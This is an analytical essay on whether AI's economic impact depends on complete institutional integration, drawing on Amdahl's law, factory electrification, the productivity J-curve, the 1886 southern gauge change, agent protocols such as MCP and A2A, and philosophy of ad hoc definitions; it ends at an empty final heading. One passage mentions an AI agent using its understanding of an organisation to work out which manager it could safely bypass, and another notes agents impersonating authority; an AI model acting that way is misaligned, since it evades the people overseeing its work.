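The claim now takes 4.6 days. However fast AI becomes at these tasks, the four-day wait remains, so the speed-up cannot exceed 2.5. If the insurer instead kept its current AI and halved the wait, by paying claims daily and letting assessors sign the small ones, the claim would take 2.6 days, a speed-up of about 3.8. Computer scientists call this arithmetic Amdahl's law.

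Automation can raise output even less than it raises speed. In an example from Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, a cotton manufacturer automates weaving when its packaging machine is already at capacity. The firm saves money on weaving but cannot ship any more cotton.

Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, in *Transformative AI and Firms*, describe a company as a network of paths from inputs to output. A firm that adds AI to its existing paths will probably gain most near the end of the process, where fewer later steps can hold up the work. Larger gains require new paths, and the firm must give up some current production to free the people who can design them. *Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effects on labour, adds that the rebuilt firm may need fewer support staff and more people to check and validate the work. Measures of how many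 of a job's tasks AI can do won't capture these changes.

But the calculation does not explain why the remaining 40% is slow. If AI cannot do that work yet, a better model will take it over without any redesign, but no model will help if the law requires a signature. The case for integration depends on how much of the 40% is slow because of such requirements rather than the limits of current AI.

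### How factories adopted electricity

The standard historical example is the electrification of American factories. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, from Faster, Please!, recounts how the economic historian Paul David used it in 1990 to explain why computers had so far done little for measured productivity. Two decades after the invention of the light bulb, only 3% of homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machinery.

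In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) traced what happened inside the factories. Under the old system, a single steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts along the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work required. The shafts turned all day even if few machines were in use, and a broken shaft stopped every machine in the room.

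The first manufacturers to install electric motors usually changed nothing else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing system of shafts.

In the 1890s some manufacturers moved to group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. This let them put related machines together and switch off a department that had no work. Coal use typically fell by 20–25%, but fuel made up at most about 3% of the cost of production, so total costs fell by less than 1%.

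Unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor, became the most common method only after the First World War. Cheaper power was again a minor benefit, since driving the machinery was less than a tenth of production costs. The major benefit came from removing the shafts, which let manufacturers arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead, light the room properly, and extend the building without halting production. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported in 1901 that output often rose by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The superintendent of a locomotive works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power.

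The equipment had to change as well. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts, and in 1904 one engineer called for a "complete re-design" around the electric motor. A 1928 textbook still described this redesign as only a trend. Motors' share of the capacity for driving machinery rose from under 5% in 1899 to 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929.

The effect on national productivity came late and then quickly. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) report that total factor productivity (output relative to the combined inputs of labour and capital) in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so a few industries cannot explain the acceleration.

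David and Wright attribute much of the delay to owners of serviceable steam-era factories, who had little reason to scrap them. Many added motors to the old equipment instead. Electricity from regional utilities also did not become much cheaper until after about 1914. They credit electricity with only part of the surge, because the end of mass immigration from Europe had also made labour scarce. Hourly industrial wages, relative to prices, were 50–70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, which pushed employers to select and use their workers better.

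This history supports the weak claim that a technology yields more in rebuilt institutions, but counts against the strong claim that the transition happens only once the rebuilding is complete. When the surge began, motors provided only about half the power for factory machinery. American manufacturing was transformed before some older plants stopped using motors to turn line shafts, which they still did in the 1960s. A former employee of a shoe factory in Maine told Devine that it had done so until 1962.

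Newer research suggests that factories became more productive soon after they electrified. Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, compared industries and counties from 1890 to 1940, using the fact that some counties lay closer to early hydroelectric plants and some industries needed more energy than others. This guards against the possibility that well-run factories were simply the first to electrify. They found that labour productivity rose rapidly, contrary to the usual account, and that investment and organisational change followed quickly. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, likewise found that North Carolina manufacturers who electrified between 1905 and 1926 gained productivity and output relative to those who did not. The long delay in the national figures may therefore be due more to how few factories had electrified than to how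 long reorganisation takes.

### The productivity J-curve

Rebuilding also distorts the statistics economists would use to detect a transformation. Much of the investment that goes with a new technology is in intangibles such as training, new procedures and better data, which national accounts measure poorly. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models the resulting distortion.

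If a firm where 100 employees make 100 units a year assigns ten of them to redesign its processes, output falls to 90. The statistics show a 10% fall in productivity because they don't count the new process as output, although it is valuable. The next year everyone returns to production, and the new process raises output to 120. The statistics now overstate productivity growth, because part of the extra output is a return on the new process, a form of capital that was never recorded. On a graph, measured productivity growth falls below true growth and later rises above it, roughly in the shape of a J.

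The hidden investment can be much larger than the visible one. Syverson (2022) cites an estimate that each dollar of computer hardware and software is associated with about $12 of a firm's market value. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use $10 in their calculation and also try values as low as $2. After their adjustment, they put American total factor productivity 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. Software accounts for most of the gap. In 2018 they found that AI's effect was small but growing, which is weak evidence about the systems of 2026.

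A dip in productivity alone does not show that gains are on the way, because a firm that spends heavily on a useless technology will have one too. Identifying a J-curve therefore requires measuring the hidden investment separately. *Unveiling the J-curve*, by Bijnens, Konings and Putseys, does this for Belgian firms, using records of what businesses bought from one another to estimate their spending on software, research, design, training and organisation. It finds a J-curve in individual firms, and returns on these intangibles well above those on traditional inputs. The data cover intangible investment in general, so they support the mechanism but don't show how deep or long the dip would be for AI.

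The distortion ends before firms have finished rebuilding. According to Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), it disappears once the hidden investment and the stock of hidden capital grow at steady rates, even if firms never stop investing.

### Skills that AI can learn only in use

Narayanan and Kapoor describe capability as an intrinsic property of a system. Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that, for most skills, capability depends on deployment. If he is right, a laboratory cannot build an AI that is superhuman at everything before integrating it.

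Reed starts by observing that AI models become good at what they have had the chance to practise. Programming suits them unusually well because the code on the internet is the work itself. For most occupations, the internet holds only descriptions of the work and advice about it. A model trained on strategy guides for the board game Dominion learns to write convincing advice, which is different from learning to win. No comparable archive records, step by step, how people close a funding round or decide which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most.

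Better algorithms might let models learn from far fewer examples, but Reed replies that this does not help if there are no relevant examples. Simulation might supply them, but an AI in a data centre cannot tell whether its simulation matches reality. He notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the submissions that pass automatic grading on SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark. Some of the necessary information does not exist until customers reveal what they want by choosing, a point he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. An isolated AI would therefore improve its test scores more than its abilities. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

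A third objection is that an AI might leave the laboratory without these skills but learn them very quickly on the job. Reed doubts that researchers could perfect such a learning method without a diverse set of real problems to test it on. This answer is less convincing, because software, mathematics and games already provide a wide range of problems, and a method that worked across all of them might well carry over to others. An AI that could learn a trade in a week would still need to be deployed to learn it, but only for that week.

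Reed admits that his view of the missing data is partly a guess, and nobody has settled how far today's training methods generalise. Even if he is right, his argument requires only broad deployment, not complete integration. A model could learn most of what there is to know about hospital scheduling from a few dozen hospitals, and the thousandth hospital would add little. AI companies could also get the data by running their own businesses, one industry at a time, as Reed suggests. His argument applies least to programming and AI research, which models can practise inside the laboratory and which matter most in the scenarios where AI becomes decisive before it is widely used.

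### Could AI do the rebuilding?

Unlike an electric motor, an AI system can help redesign the workplace that adopts it, by proposing a new workflow, writing the software for it, training the staff and monitoring the results. This possibility is the core of the case for fast diffusion, and Sarma and colleagues identify the speed of diffusion as one of the main points on which forecasters disagree. Chatterji and colleagues observe that new kinds of organisational knowledge usually take many years to build up, but that AI agents could shorten that time by building their own. Inference Magazine expects most deployment difficulties to diminish as models learn to handle longer tasks, though it still forecasts growth that is fast by historical standards rather than explosive.

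AI may also learn to work in organisations that have not been redesigned. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) treats this ability as separate from technical skill, because the agent has to cope with scattered knowledge, divided authority and conflicting interests. The ability does not appear to be uniquely human. The paper also distinguishes it from appropriate conduct. Most firms would not want an agent that used its good understanding of the organisation to work out which manager it could safely bypass.

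The history of electricity is a doubtful guide for other reasons too. Factory owners delayed partly because they did not want to write off buildings and engines that still worked, and an insurer's claims department has much less heavy equipment to scrap. Some technologies have also needed far less rebuilding. Devine points out that manufacturers who switched from water power to steam changed their factory design far less than those who switched to electricity. The IMF (2025), however, lists steam among the technologies that required broad reorganisation, because it moved workers into factories. Both can be right, because the amount of rebuilding depends on how people worked before, and mills with water wheels had already gathered their workers in one place.

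A critic writing as oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that a slow start does not prove that AI is like earlier technologies. That seems right. Electricity shows that a surge can follow a long delay, but not how long the delay will be for a technology that helps with its own adoption.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits on AI are external to the systems, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. Making a model more capable does not get it licensed, change liability law or win over a workforce that opposes it. This is their best answer to the objection, but it is partly a recommendation, since they write that the limits "are (and should be)" external. A government or company that wanted faster results could relax them, so how long they last will depend on politics and competition as well as technology.

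Competition shortened the process for electricity. Utilities found it easier to sell unit drive to firms building new plants than to firms with their own generators, and Chatterji and colleagues expect AI-based newcomers to have a similar opportunity because reorganising incumbents is costly. Suppliers also helped. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and install them for free, much as OpenAI now sends engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere.

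The objection therefore casts more doubt on how long rebuilding must take than on whether it is needed. Where the same managers control the whole process, as in the insurer's claims department, AI could plausibly cut years of redesign to months. It can do much less where the delay comes from people outside the organisation. A hospital might use AI to redesign its radiology department in a week, then wait years for legislators to decide who is liable for a missed tumour and for insurers and other hospitals to agree on how to record the model's findings.

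## The case for integration: systems and information conventions

If hospitals and insurers never agree on how to record a scan result, they can still exchange it, but someone has to build a translator for every pair of systems that record it differently. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of systems. With n systems, the hospitals and insurers need up to

n(n − 1)/2 translators

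With a shared convention, each system needs only one adapter to convert between its own records and the common format, so n systems need n adapters. Fifty systems would need 50 adapters, compared with 1,225 translators if each pair had its own. Small groups gain little from a convention, since two systems need one translator or two adapters, and three systems need three of either. In a group of 50 without a convention, a hospital that replaced its software could break 49 translators at once. Adding a fifty-first system would require 50 new translators, or one adapter with a convention.

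Each new adopter also makes the convention more useful to the others, which economists call a network effect. Among 50 systems, the second to adopt creates one connection and the fiftieth creates 49. When 25 have adopted the convention, it covers 300 of the 1,225 possible pairs, or about a quarter. When 45 have adopted it, it covers 81%.

This is the best argument for caring whether integration is complete, because late adopters add more connections than early ones. But the gain rises smoothly. The fiftieth system adds only one more connection than the forty-ninth, so there is no jump when the last system joins. The calculation also gives every connection equal value. If the largest hospitals and insurers join first, the last system may belong to a clinic that sends only a few letters a year, and connecting it would add little.

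Network effects also make a convention hard to start, because the first adopter pays for an adapter that connects it to nobody.

### The gauge change of 1886

The railways of the American South finished integrating on 1 June 1886, and few other networks have such a definite completion date. Gross (2019), in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, describes how the railways did it and measures what followed.

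Early American railways served local needs, and each company's chief engineer chose the gauge, the distance between the rails. By the 1880s nearly all lines outside the South used 4 feet 8.5 inches, while most southern lines used 5 feet. Where the two met, steam hoists lifted each car so that crews could swap the wheel assembly underneath. This required yards full of spare assemblies, and the mismatched cars had to run slowly and could tip over on curves. One southern railway, the Cincinnati, New Orleans and Texas Pacific, spent $32,365 dealing with changes of gauge in 1884, when its net income was $9,210.

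A railway could not easily solve this alone. Converting a line at the edge of the region would move the break to the other end of that line, and converting one in the interior would create a second break for through traffic. The southern railways coordinated because most already belonged to a cartel, the Southern Railway and Steamship Association, which fixed freight rates. Its members agreed in 1885 to convert and settled the details the following February. In 36 hours, crews moved one rail three inches inwards along 13,000 miles of track, to a gauge of 4 feet 9 inches, close enough to the standard for trains to run through. The compatible share of southern track rose from 29% in 1885 to 92% in 1887.

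Gross used the cartel's records of merchandise shipments between 1883 and 1890 on 52 routes from four northern ports to 13 southern destinations. He compared rail traffic with steamship traffic, which had always bypassed the breaks in gauge, before and after the change on both short and long routes. Distance matters because swapping a car's wheels cost the same whatever the distance, so it made up more of the total cost of a short journey. Steamships are an imperfect comparison because they lost some of the traffic that the railways gained, so Gross also modelled each side's market share, with similar results.

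On the shortest quarter of routes, the railways' share of traffic rose from 40% to 56%. On the longest quarter, it fell from 23% to 19%, a change that could be due to chance. Gross estimates that on the shortest route, about 500 miles, rail traffic rose by 50% and steamship traffic fell by 30%. The effect disappeared at roughly 700 to 750 miles.

Total traffic, however, grew no faster on short routes than on long ones. Prices hardly changed either: on the 36 routes for which Gross found rate tables, the only changes between March 1886 and July 1887 were small increases on two. Investors evidently expected the railways to keep the savings. By the end of June 1886, shares in the Louisville and Nashville, the South's largest railway, had returned 17 percentage points more than would have been expected from the wider market's performance.

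Gross attributes this mainly to the cartel. In his model, colluding carriers pass on only a quarter of the cost saving, and may pass on nothing if renegotiating prices is difficult, as it was for this cartel. Competing carriers would have passed on more, but they might not have recovered the cost of converting, so the conversion could have happened later or piecemeal. Gross also considers that trade may have needed more than four years to respond, or that the gauge may have affected whether shippers chose rail or sea but not whether they shipped at all. His comparison would also miss any growth that was equally strong on short and long routes.

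Even so, the railway case suggests that complete technical integration is not enough to produce economic change. The railways joined the national network in two days, but their customers paid the same rates and, as far as the records show, shipped no more. Hospitals could likewise adopt one format for AI findings while their software suppliers keep the savings.

### Conventions for AI agents

Software companies face the same arithmetic with AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software. *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025, updated November 2026) gives the example of ten AI applications and 100 tools. Connecting each application to each tool could take 1,000 custom integrations, but with a shared protocol it takes 110.

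The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, standardises how AI applications connect to outside tools and data. A hospital that wanted to open its records system to AI would run an MCP server, which lists the functions an AI can call (such as looking up a test result), the data it can read, and ready-made prompts. Any application that supports the protocol could then use the server.

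Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), released in April 2025, covers connections between agents. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and delegate tasks. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that engineers in finance and supply chains used to write custom code for each pair of agents from different frameworks. IBM merged its own agent protocol into A2A in August 2025.

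Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic donated MCP in December 2025, as *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (Soria Parra, 2025) announced, and A2A followed in August 2026. The foundation's leading members include Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. A group of core maintainers decides which proposals enter the MCP specification. Rival companies therefore have somewhere to agree on technical matters without also having to fix prices, unlike the southern railways, which did both.

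MCP has spread quickly. Its two main software kits had about 656 million downloads in the 30 days to mid-November 2026, according to *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. The official registry listed 64,935 servers, up from nearly 2,000 a year earlier. But downloads are a poor measure of use, because automated systems can fetch the same package repeatedly. Monthly downloads of the Python kit fell by 30% between August and September, while new server listings rose by more than 80%.

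Tool calls are better evidence. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that calls from ChatGPT users in August were 98 times their January level, but does not give the absolute number. The software-monitoring company Honeycomb said in July that agents made nearly 20% of its customers' interactive queries.

More than 150 organisations are usually said to support A2A, though "support" may mean anything from an endorsement to daily use. Some use it at scale. Huawei, for example, has made it the standard link between its phone assistant and the agents inside apps.

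These conventions still have large gaps. On 10 November, MCP's maintainers wrote that saving a PDF from a conversation to cloud storage still required custom arrangements, and that they hoped to finish a standard method by the end of the year. The protocols also standardise how systems exchange messages more than what the messages mean. In the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), Luca Muscariello, an engineer at Cisco, calls A2A a "syntactic layer" and describes richer semantics as future work. For example, a scan result retrieved through MCP might be marked "positive" without specifying whether that means a diagnosis or a flag for further review.

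### Language models as universal translators

Agents may not need everyone to agree on meanings, because language models can work them out from context. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) calls such agents a "universal adapter". Like Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker, they can convert one format into another and use screens built for people. If a translator costs almost nothing, needing 1,225 of them would not be a problem. A hospital could also start immediately, without waiting for insurers to agree.

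A 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University supports part of this argument, although it is sceptical of most grand claims about AI. The branches of the US armed forces use such different terminology that the Department of Defense runs a programme to agree on definitions. The essay describes language models as extremely well suited to translating between these jargons. But some differences in terminology reflect differences in how the branches operate, and a fluent translation can hide those differences until an operation goes wrong. The essay predicts that the benefits will outweigh this drawback on average.

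The hoists at the southern border were adapters too. They let freight through for years, but their cost rose with the traffic, whereas the railways had to move the rails only once. A model that translates every record also costs something each time, and its errors accumulate. If it preserves the meaning of 99% of records, and each record goes through five translations in a row, about 95% arrive intact:

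0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95

Developers can avoid much of this by having the model write a fixed translation program once, which they then test and reuse. This seems to be the strongest version of the counter-argument, and it largely defeats the case for conventions where two systems differ only in how they arrange the same information.

### Authority, liability and identifiers

Other problems remain no matter how well a model can read. An agent that understands an insurer's claim form still needs permission to submit one. Model Context Protocol (2026), which announces the July specification, reports that developers spend most of their integration time on authorisation.

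The maintainers made agent identity one of five priorities in the roadmap they published on 22 August. Their reasoning, quoted in *From Humans at the Screen to Processes in the Cloud* (2026), is that the existing design relies on a person clicking to approve access in a browser, but agents increasingly run unattended, act for people who are offline, and pass narrower permissions to other agents. The receiving system needs a standard way to check whom an agent represents and what it may do. Making agents more intelligent cannot remove this need, because a system that accepted an honest agent's unverified claim of authority would also have to accept the same claim from an impostor.

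Partial solutions exist. A2A now has signed agent cards, which let agents verify each other's identity, and a related payments protocol can provide cryptographic evidence that a user agreed to a purchase. *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective* (2025) argues that MCP's success depends on common rules for authentication, usage quotas and audits.

Liability is harder to settle when a model has interpreted the record. Suppose a radiologist writes "no tumour seen", a model converts this to "no tumour", and the family doctor cancels a follow-up scan. If the hospital and the doctor had agreed on a set of codes, a court could ask which of them had departed from it. With a model in between, the hospital, the doctor and the model's supplier can each blame the others. A convention gives a contract or a law something definite to refer to, although it does not decide who pays.

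Common identifiers solve a different problem, which is telling whether two records belong to the same person. Two records for a Maria Garcia with the same date of birth may describe one patient or two, and even a perfect reader may be unable to tell which from the records alone. A model can estimate the odds, but even if it matches 99.9% of patients correctly, a registry of a million people will contain 1,000 wrong matches. A shared patient number would prevent most of these errors, but someone has to issue it and every institution has to use it.

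However, hospitals and insurers can build such agreements gradually. A hospital can agree on permissions and codes with its three main insurers and benefit before the rest join, so needing agreement doesn't mean that everyone must take part.

### Knowledge that nobody has recorded

A shared format can carry only what someone has written down. Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy efficiently, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people who know the circumstances of a particular time and place. Much of it is tacit: people can use it but struggle to put it into words. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask whether AI could make this knowledge transferable.

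Their model has a headquarters and local managers, as in a chain of cafés. Owning a café gives a manager a reason to invest effort in it, for example by learning what the neighbourhood likes. But the cafés may be worth more if headquarters runs them together. Let λ be the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of an extra investment, and let α be the share of an investment's value that a manager could realise without headquarters. With two managers, central ownership is certain to be better if

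λ > 1 + 3α

If α is 0.2, joint direction has to raise the value of investment by more than 60%. The result assumes that headquarters can acquire the managers' knowledge. If it cannot, the managers should own the cafés, which is Hayek's conclusion.

Headquarters may also have too much information to handle. Suppose there are N managers and it can process information from only K of them. The condition becomes

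λ > (N/K) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

With 50 cafés and the same α, λ must exceed about 6.0 if headquarters can follow ten of them, but only about 1.2 if it can follow all 50. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI shifts the balance by increasing how much information headquarters can process and by making local knowledge transferable. It does the latter by digitising old records, learning experts' habits from traces of their work, and finding patterns no person had noticed. The model is too simple to predict how far the shift will go, but the direction is plausible.

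They cite Walmart as an early example. From 1987, a satellite network showed headquarters each product's sales in every store, and central managers decided what each store would stock. This also suggests a limit to the universal-adapter argument, since headquarters could hardly have compared thousands of products across stores without common product codes. The company's models learned from sales data that these earlier codes had made comparable.

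Some knowledge will take longer to transfer. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention rare situations with little data, unusual personal preferences, and signals that only someone on the spot can perceive. They expect such cases to become less important as AI improves. But a nurse's sense that a patient looks worse than yesterday isn't recorded anywhere, so a model in a distant data centre cannot process it. The hospital would first have to put sensors or AI on the ward, or have the nurse write it down.

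Central ownership can also substitute for a convention. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that a hub replaces n(n − 1) links between managers, counting each direction separately, with n links to the centre. A company that bought all 50 hospitals could impose a format instead of negotiating one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms and more concentrated industries, so AI may speed up integration partly by reducing the number of parties that have to agree. The owners of those firms might then keep the savings, as the southern railways did.

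### AI as a social technology

The essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute compares AI to markets and bureaucracies. It calls all three social technologies because they reorganise relations among people, and argues that each works by reducing a complicated reality to simpler categories. A price summarises what buyers and sellers know about a product, and a census category summarises a household. On this view, a language model summarises an enormous body of text. Every such summary leaves something out, and people often fight over what it leaves out because the choice affects who gains.

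The essay's example is the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Standard grades let buyers purchase wheat without inspecting it, which made a national market possible. But the owners of grain elevators, where the wheat was stored, could mix just enough good wheat into a poor batch to raise its grade. The farmers who sold to them felt cheated but found it hard to explain how a system that seemed so technical worked against them. A code for "urgent" scan results could have similar effects if it determined which patients an insurer would pay to treat first.

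AI may make such problems harder to notice. Statistical models trade accuracy in rare cases for accuracy in common ones. An official who meets a case that fits no category can reinterpret the rule, whereas an automated system may apply the nearest category without signaling that the fit is poor. Institutions that run on AI therefore still need a way to find out when their categories have stopped working, and to change them.

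This makes it difficult to say when integration of this kind would be complete. The southern railways could finish their conversion because the gauge stayed the same afterwards. People keep revising the categories that markets and bureaucracies use as circumstances change and as others learn to exploit them, and the conventions for AI agents are changing faster still. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) commits the maintainers to two new specifications a year, with the next due on 30 March 2027. A hospital network that adopted every current convention by the end of 2026 could have more work to do by the spring.

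## The objection that "complete integration" is ad hoc

If every new specification reopens the work of integration, critics can fairly ask why anyone would date a transformation from its completion. Some will answer that there is no good reason and that the criterion is ad hoc, in the usual sense that someone adopted it to get out of one difficulty and it has nothing else to recommend it. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about what exactly is wrong with ad hoc ideas.

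### Ad hoc hypotheses in science

Jeroen Smid's *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions* uses the example of a theory that all bread nourishes. One August, at least five people in the French village of Pont-Saint-Esprit died after eating bread. Someone could save the theory by adding "except the bread in Pont-Saint-Esprit that August". The amended theory fits the facts, but it doesn't explain why that bread was different. Someone else could explain the deaths by making a different exception, that bread nourishes unless it contains a poison, and adding that this bread contained poisonous ergot.

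In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Karl Popper allows scientists to rescue a threatened theory by adding a hypothesis only if the addition makes the theory more testable, so that it rules out more than before. His example of a bad rescue is FitzGerald and Lorentz's suggestion that objects shrink slightly in the direction they are moving. Physicists had believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether, but Michelson and Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through it. The shrinkage would hide that motion, but Popper thought the suggestion had no testable consequences of its own.

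He later conceded the point. Schindler recounts in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses* that the contraction hypothesis did make a new prediction, which the Kennedy–Thorndike experiment falsified. Physicists had considered it ad hoc anyway, and Lorentz himself admitted that inventing a special hypothesis for each new result was "somewhat artificial". Many philosophers instead ask whether a hypothesis has any support apart from the problem that prompted it. This test does not match scientists' judgements either. Adams and Le Verrier postulated an unseen planet in 1845–46 purely to account for irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but there is no evidence that astronomers thought this ad hoc, even before they found Neptune.

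Smid's own definition is based on explanation, so it also applies outside the laboratory. Under this definition, a solution is ad hoc if it does not explain how the problem arose, or if no good explanation supports it, when one could reasonably ask for both explanations.

Lakatos (1973), in *Science and Pseudoscience*, thought we should judge whole research programmes rather than single hypotheses. Each programme has a hard core of central claims and a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses that its supporters adjust when predictions fail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, a programme is progressive if its new versions predict unexpected facts and some of those predictions come true. Edmond Halley used Newton's physics to predict the return of a comet, whereas Marxists, in Lakatos's view, only explained their failed predictions afterwards.

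### Can a definition be ad hoc?

"Complete integration" can be part of a hypothesis or part of a definition. The hypothesis is that change on the scale of the industrial revolution arrives when, and only when, institutions have finished integrating AI, which could turn out to be false. The definition is a decision to use the word "transition" for the moment when they finish, so it can be useless but not false.

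The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) describes several kinds of definition, each with its own standard. A stipulative definition assigns a meaning and need not match earlier usage. A descriptive definition must fit existing usage. An explicative definition preserves a term's central uses and revises the rest for some purpose. A criterion for transformative change is explicative, because forecasters want it to make an idea they already have more precise.

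The philosopher Rudolf Carnap held that an explication should be similar to the old concept, exact, fruitful and simple. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives "planet" as an example. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union required a planet to orbit the Sun, be nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This definition excluded Pluto but kept the other eight planets. An astronomer could object that it is unhelpful, but could hardly call it false.

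By Carnap's standards for a good concept, "complete integration" is simple but inexact, since there is no agreement on which institutions count. It is also doubtful that it matches the ordinary idea of a transformation, because historians speak of industrial revolutions that left many workshops unchanged. It is fruitful only if something else of interest happens when integration is complete, which is the hypothesis in question.

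Defenders of the criterion therefore have to decide whether they are defending a definition or a claim about what will happen. Someone who answers every counterexample with "that is how I define the transition" can no longer infer that nothing momentous will happen before complete integration. Popper forbade quiet changes in the use of a word. He allowed scientists to change their definitions if the change was useful, but they then had to re-examine the whole theory as if it were new.

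### Why integration?

The most direct objection is that nobody has given an independent reason for choosing complete integration as the threshold. One could equally date the transition from the day every school teaches with AI, or the day data centres use half the world's electricity.

This complaint is only partly right. Economists had reasons to care about integration long before anyone applied them to AI, including the history of factory electrification and the arithmetic of bottlenecks. By Smid's standard, these reasons resemble the poison in the bread, since they explain why a capable technology may change little at first. But they show only that rebuilding institutions matters, and don't justify setting the threshold at the day the last institution finishes.

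### Electricity and other unfinished transformations

The history of electrification is evidence against treating complete integration as the threshold. American manufacturing productivity surged when factories were only about half electrified, so requiring complete electrification would date the transformation decades too late.

Older cases look similar. *Transformative AI and scenario planning for AI x-risk* reports that Ben Garfinkel counts domesticated crops and the steam engine as revolutionary technologies, meaning they supported an especially fundamental transformation in economic production. Farming transformed the societies that adopted it, although other peoples kept hunting and gathering for thousands of years. Garfinkel's own benchmark for AI, "near-complete automation", at least allows for exceptions.

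Complete integration is not sufficient for transformative change either. The southern railways finished changing their gauge in two days, but as far as the records show, their customers shipped no more than before.

A defender can reply that completeness applies to a single plant and not to a whole country. A factory that used one electric motor to turn its old shafts had not finished until it put a motor on every machine. The evidence supports this version much better, because the large gains did come to plants that had rebuilt thoroughly. The reply is good, but it changes the national criterion to how many factories have finished, and the electrical case suggests that about half was enough.

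### A moving end point

Institutions also keep changing while they integrate AI. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor call humans "a moving target". As AI makes some tasks cheap, they lose economic value and people move to tasks that haven't been automated yet. Each move creates new work that AI has yet to be integrated into.

A simple model shows how this could continue indefinitely. Suppose that every year institutions integrate AI into a fraction a of the work that still lacks it, while a fraction b of the integrated work gives way to new work that has to start again. The integrated share then settles where the gains and losses balance:

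integrated share = a ÷ (a + b)

If a is 50% and b is 10%, the share settles at 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 83%. The society never reaches 100%, even though nobody in this example is slow or obstructive.

The obvious repair is to freeze the list of institutions and tasks at a particular date. Davidson does this for capability when he weights tasks by what people earned from them in 2020. With a list frozen in 2026, the end point would not move, and a society could in principle reach it. But the list would become less relevant every year. By 2045 a country might have integrated AI into everything on it while most of its people did work not on the list. If the defenders then updated the list, Popper's rule would apply, and they would have to justify the new criterion from scratch.

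### Institutions that may not be there

Complete integration is supposed to mean that no important institution still bypasses AI. Using it as the test for every transformation assumes that important institutions will remain. In Patel's scenario, AI-run firms put many of the old ones out of business. In Yudkowsky's, a system developed in one laboratory could end them all. Read literally, the test would then be passed, because no institutions would be left to bypass AI. A criterion that human extinction could satisfy is clearly flawed.

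The problem also takes less dramatic forms. *The singularity and our institutions* (Oman Observer, August 2026) argues that governments should ask whether the assumptions behind modern institutions would survive a singularity, and that this matters more than whether one has formally begun. A reader from Argentina, commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's site AI as Normal Technology, objects that they assume capable regulators and functioning courts, which much of the world lacks. A country with weak courts might adopt AI quickly but never integrate it into the kind of institutions Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

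Defenders can reasonably restrict the criterion to gradual economic change in societies whose institutions persist. A definition can have a limited scope, just as a doctor's criterion for recovery from a broken leg need not apply to drowning. But under this restriction, a forecaster who says that transformation is decades away because integration will take decades has made no prediction about changes that would not go through institutions.

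### Is there anything special about 100%?

If the benefits simply accumulate one hospital at a time, a critic can argue that 100% is just a round number.

But Amdahl's law, the arithmetic behind the insurer's slow claims, implies that some processes do behave differently near the end. If AI performs its steps 100 times as fast as people did, and those steps used to fill a share x of the time, then

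speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − x) + x/100)

The process runs about 9 times as fast as before at 90%, about 50 times as fast at 99%, and 100 times as fast at 100%, so the last 1% doubles the speed. This is the best argument for completion in the integration literature, although writers seldom use it that way. Narayanan and Kapoor apply a related idea to whole economies, predicting that the weakest sector will hold back long-term growth.

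Even here the curve is smooth, and a process that runs 50 times as fast as before has surely been transformed already. The formula also describes a single chain of steps, while an economy contains many chains running side by side. A shipping company that has automated everything does not have to wait for a museum that has not. If one institution does hold up the others, as a licensing office might, then that institution's progress is what matters, regardless of whether the museum ever catches up.

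### An excuse for every failed forecast

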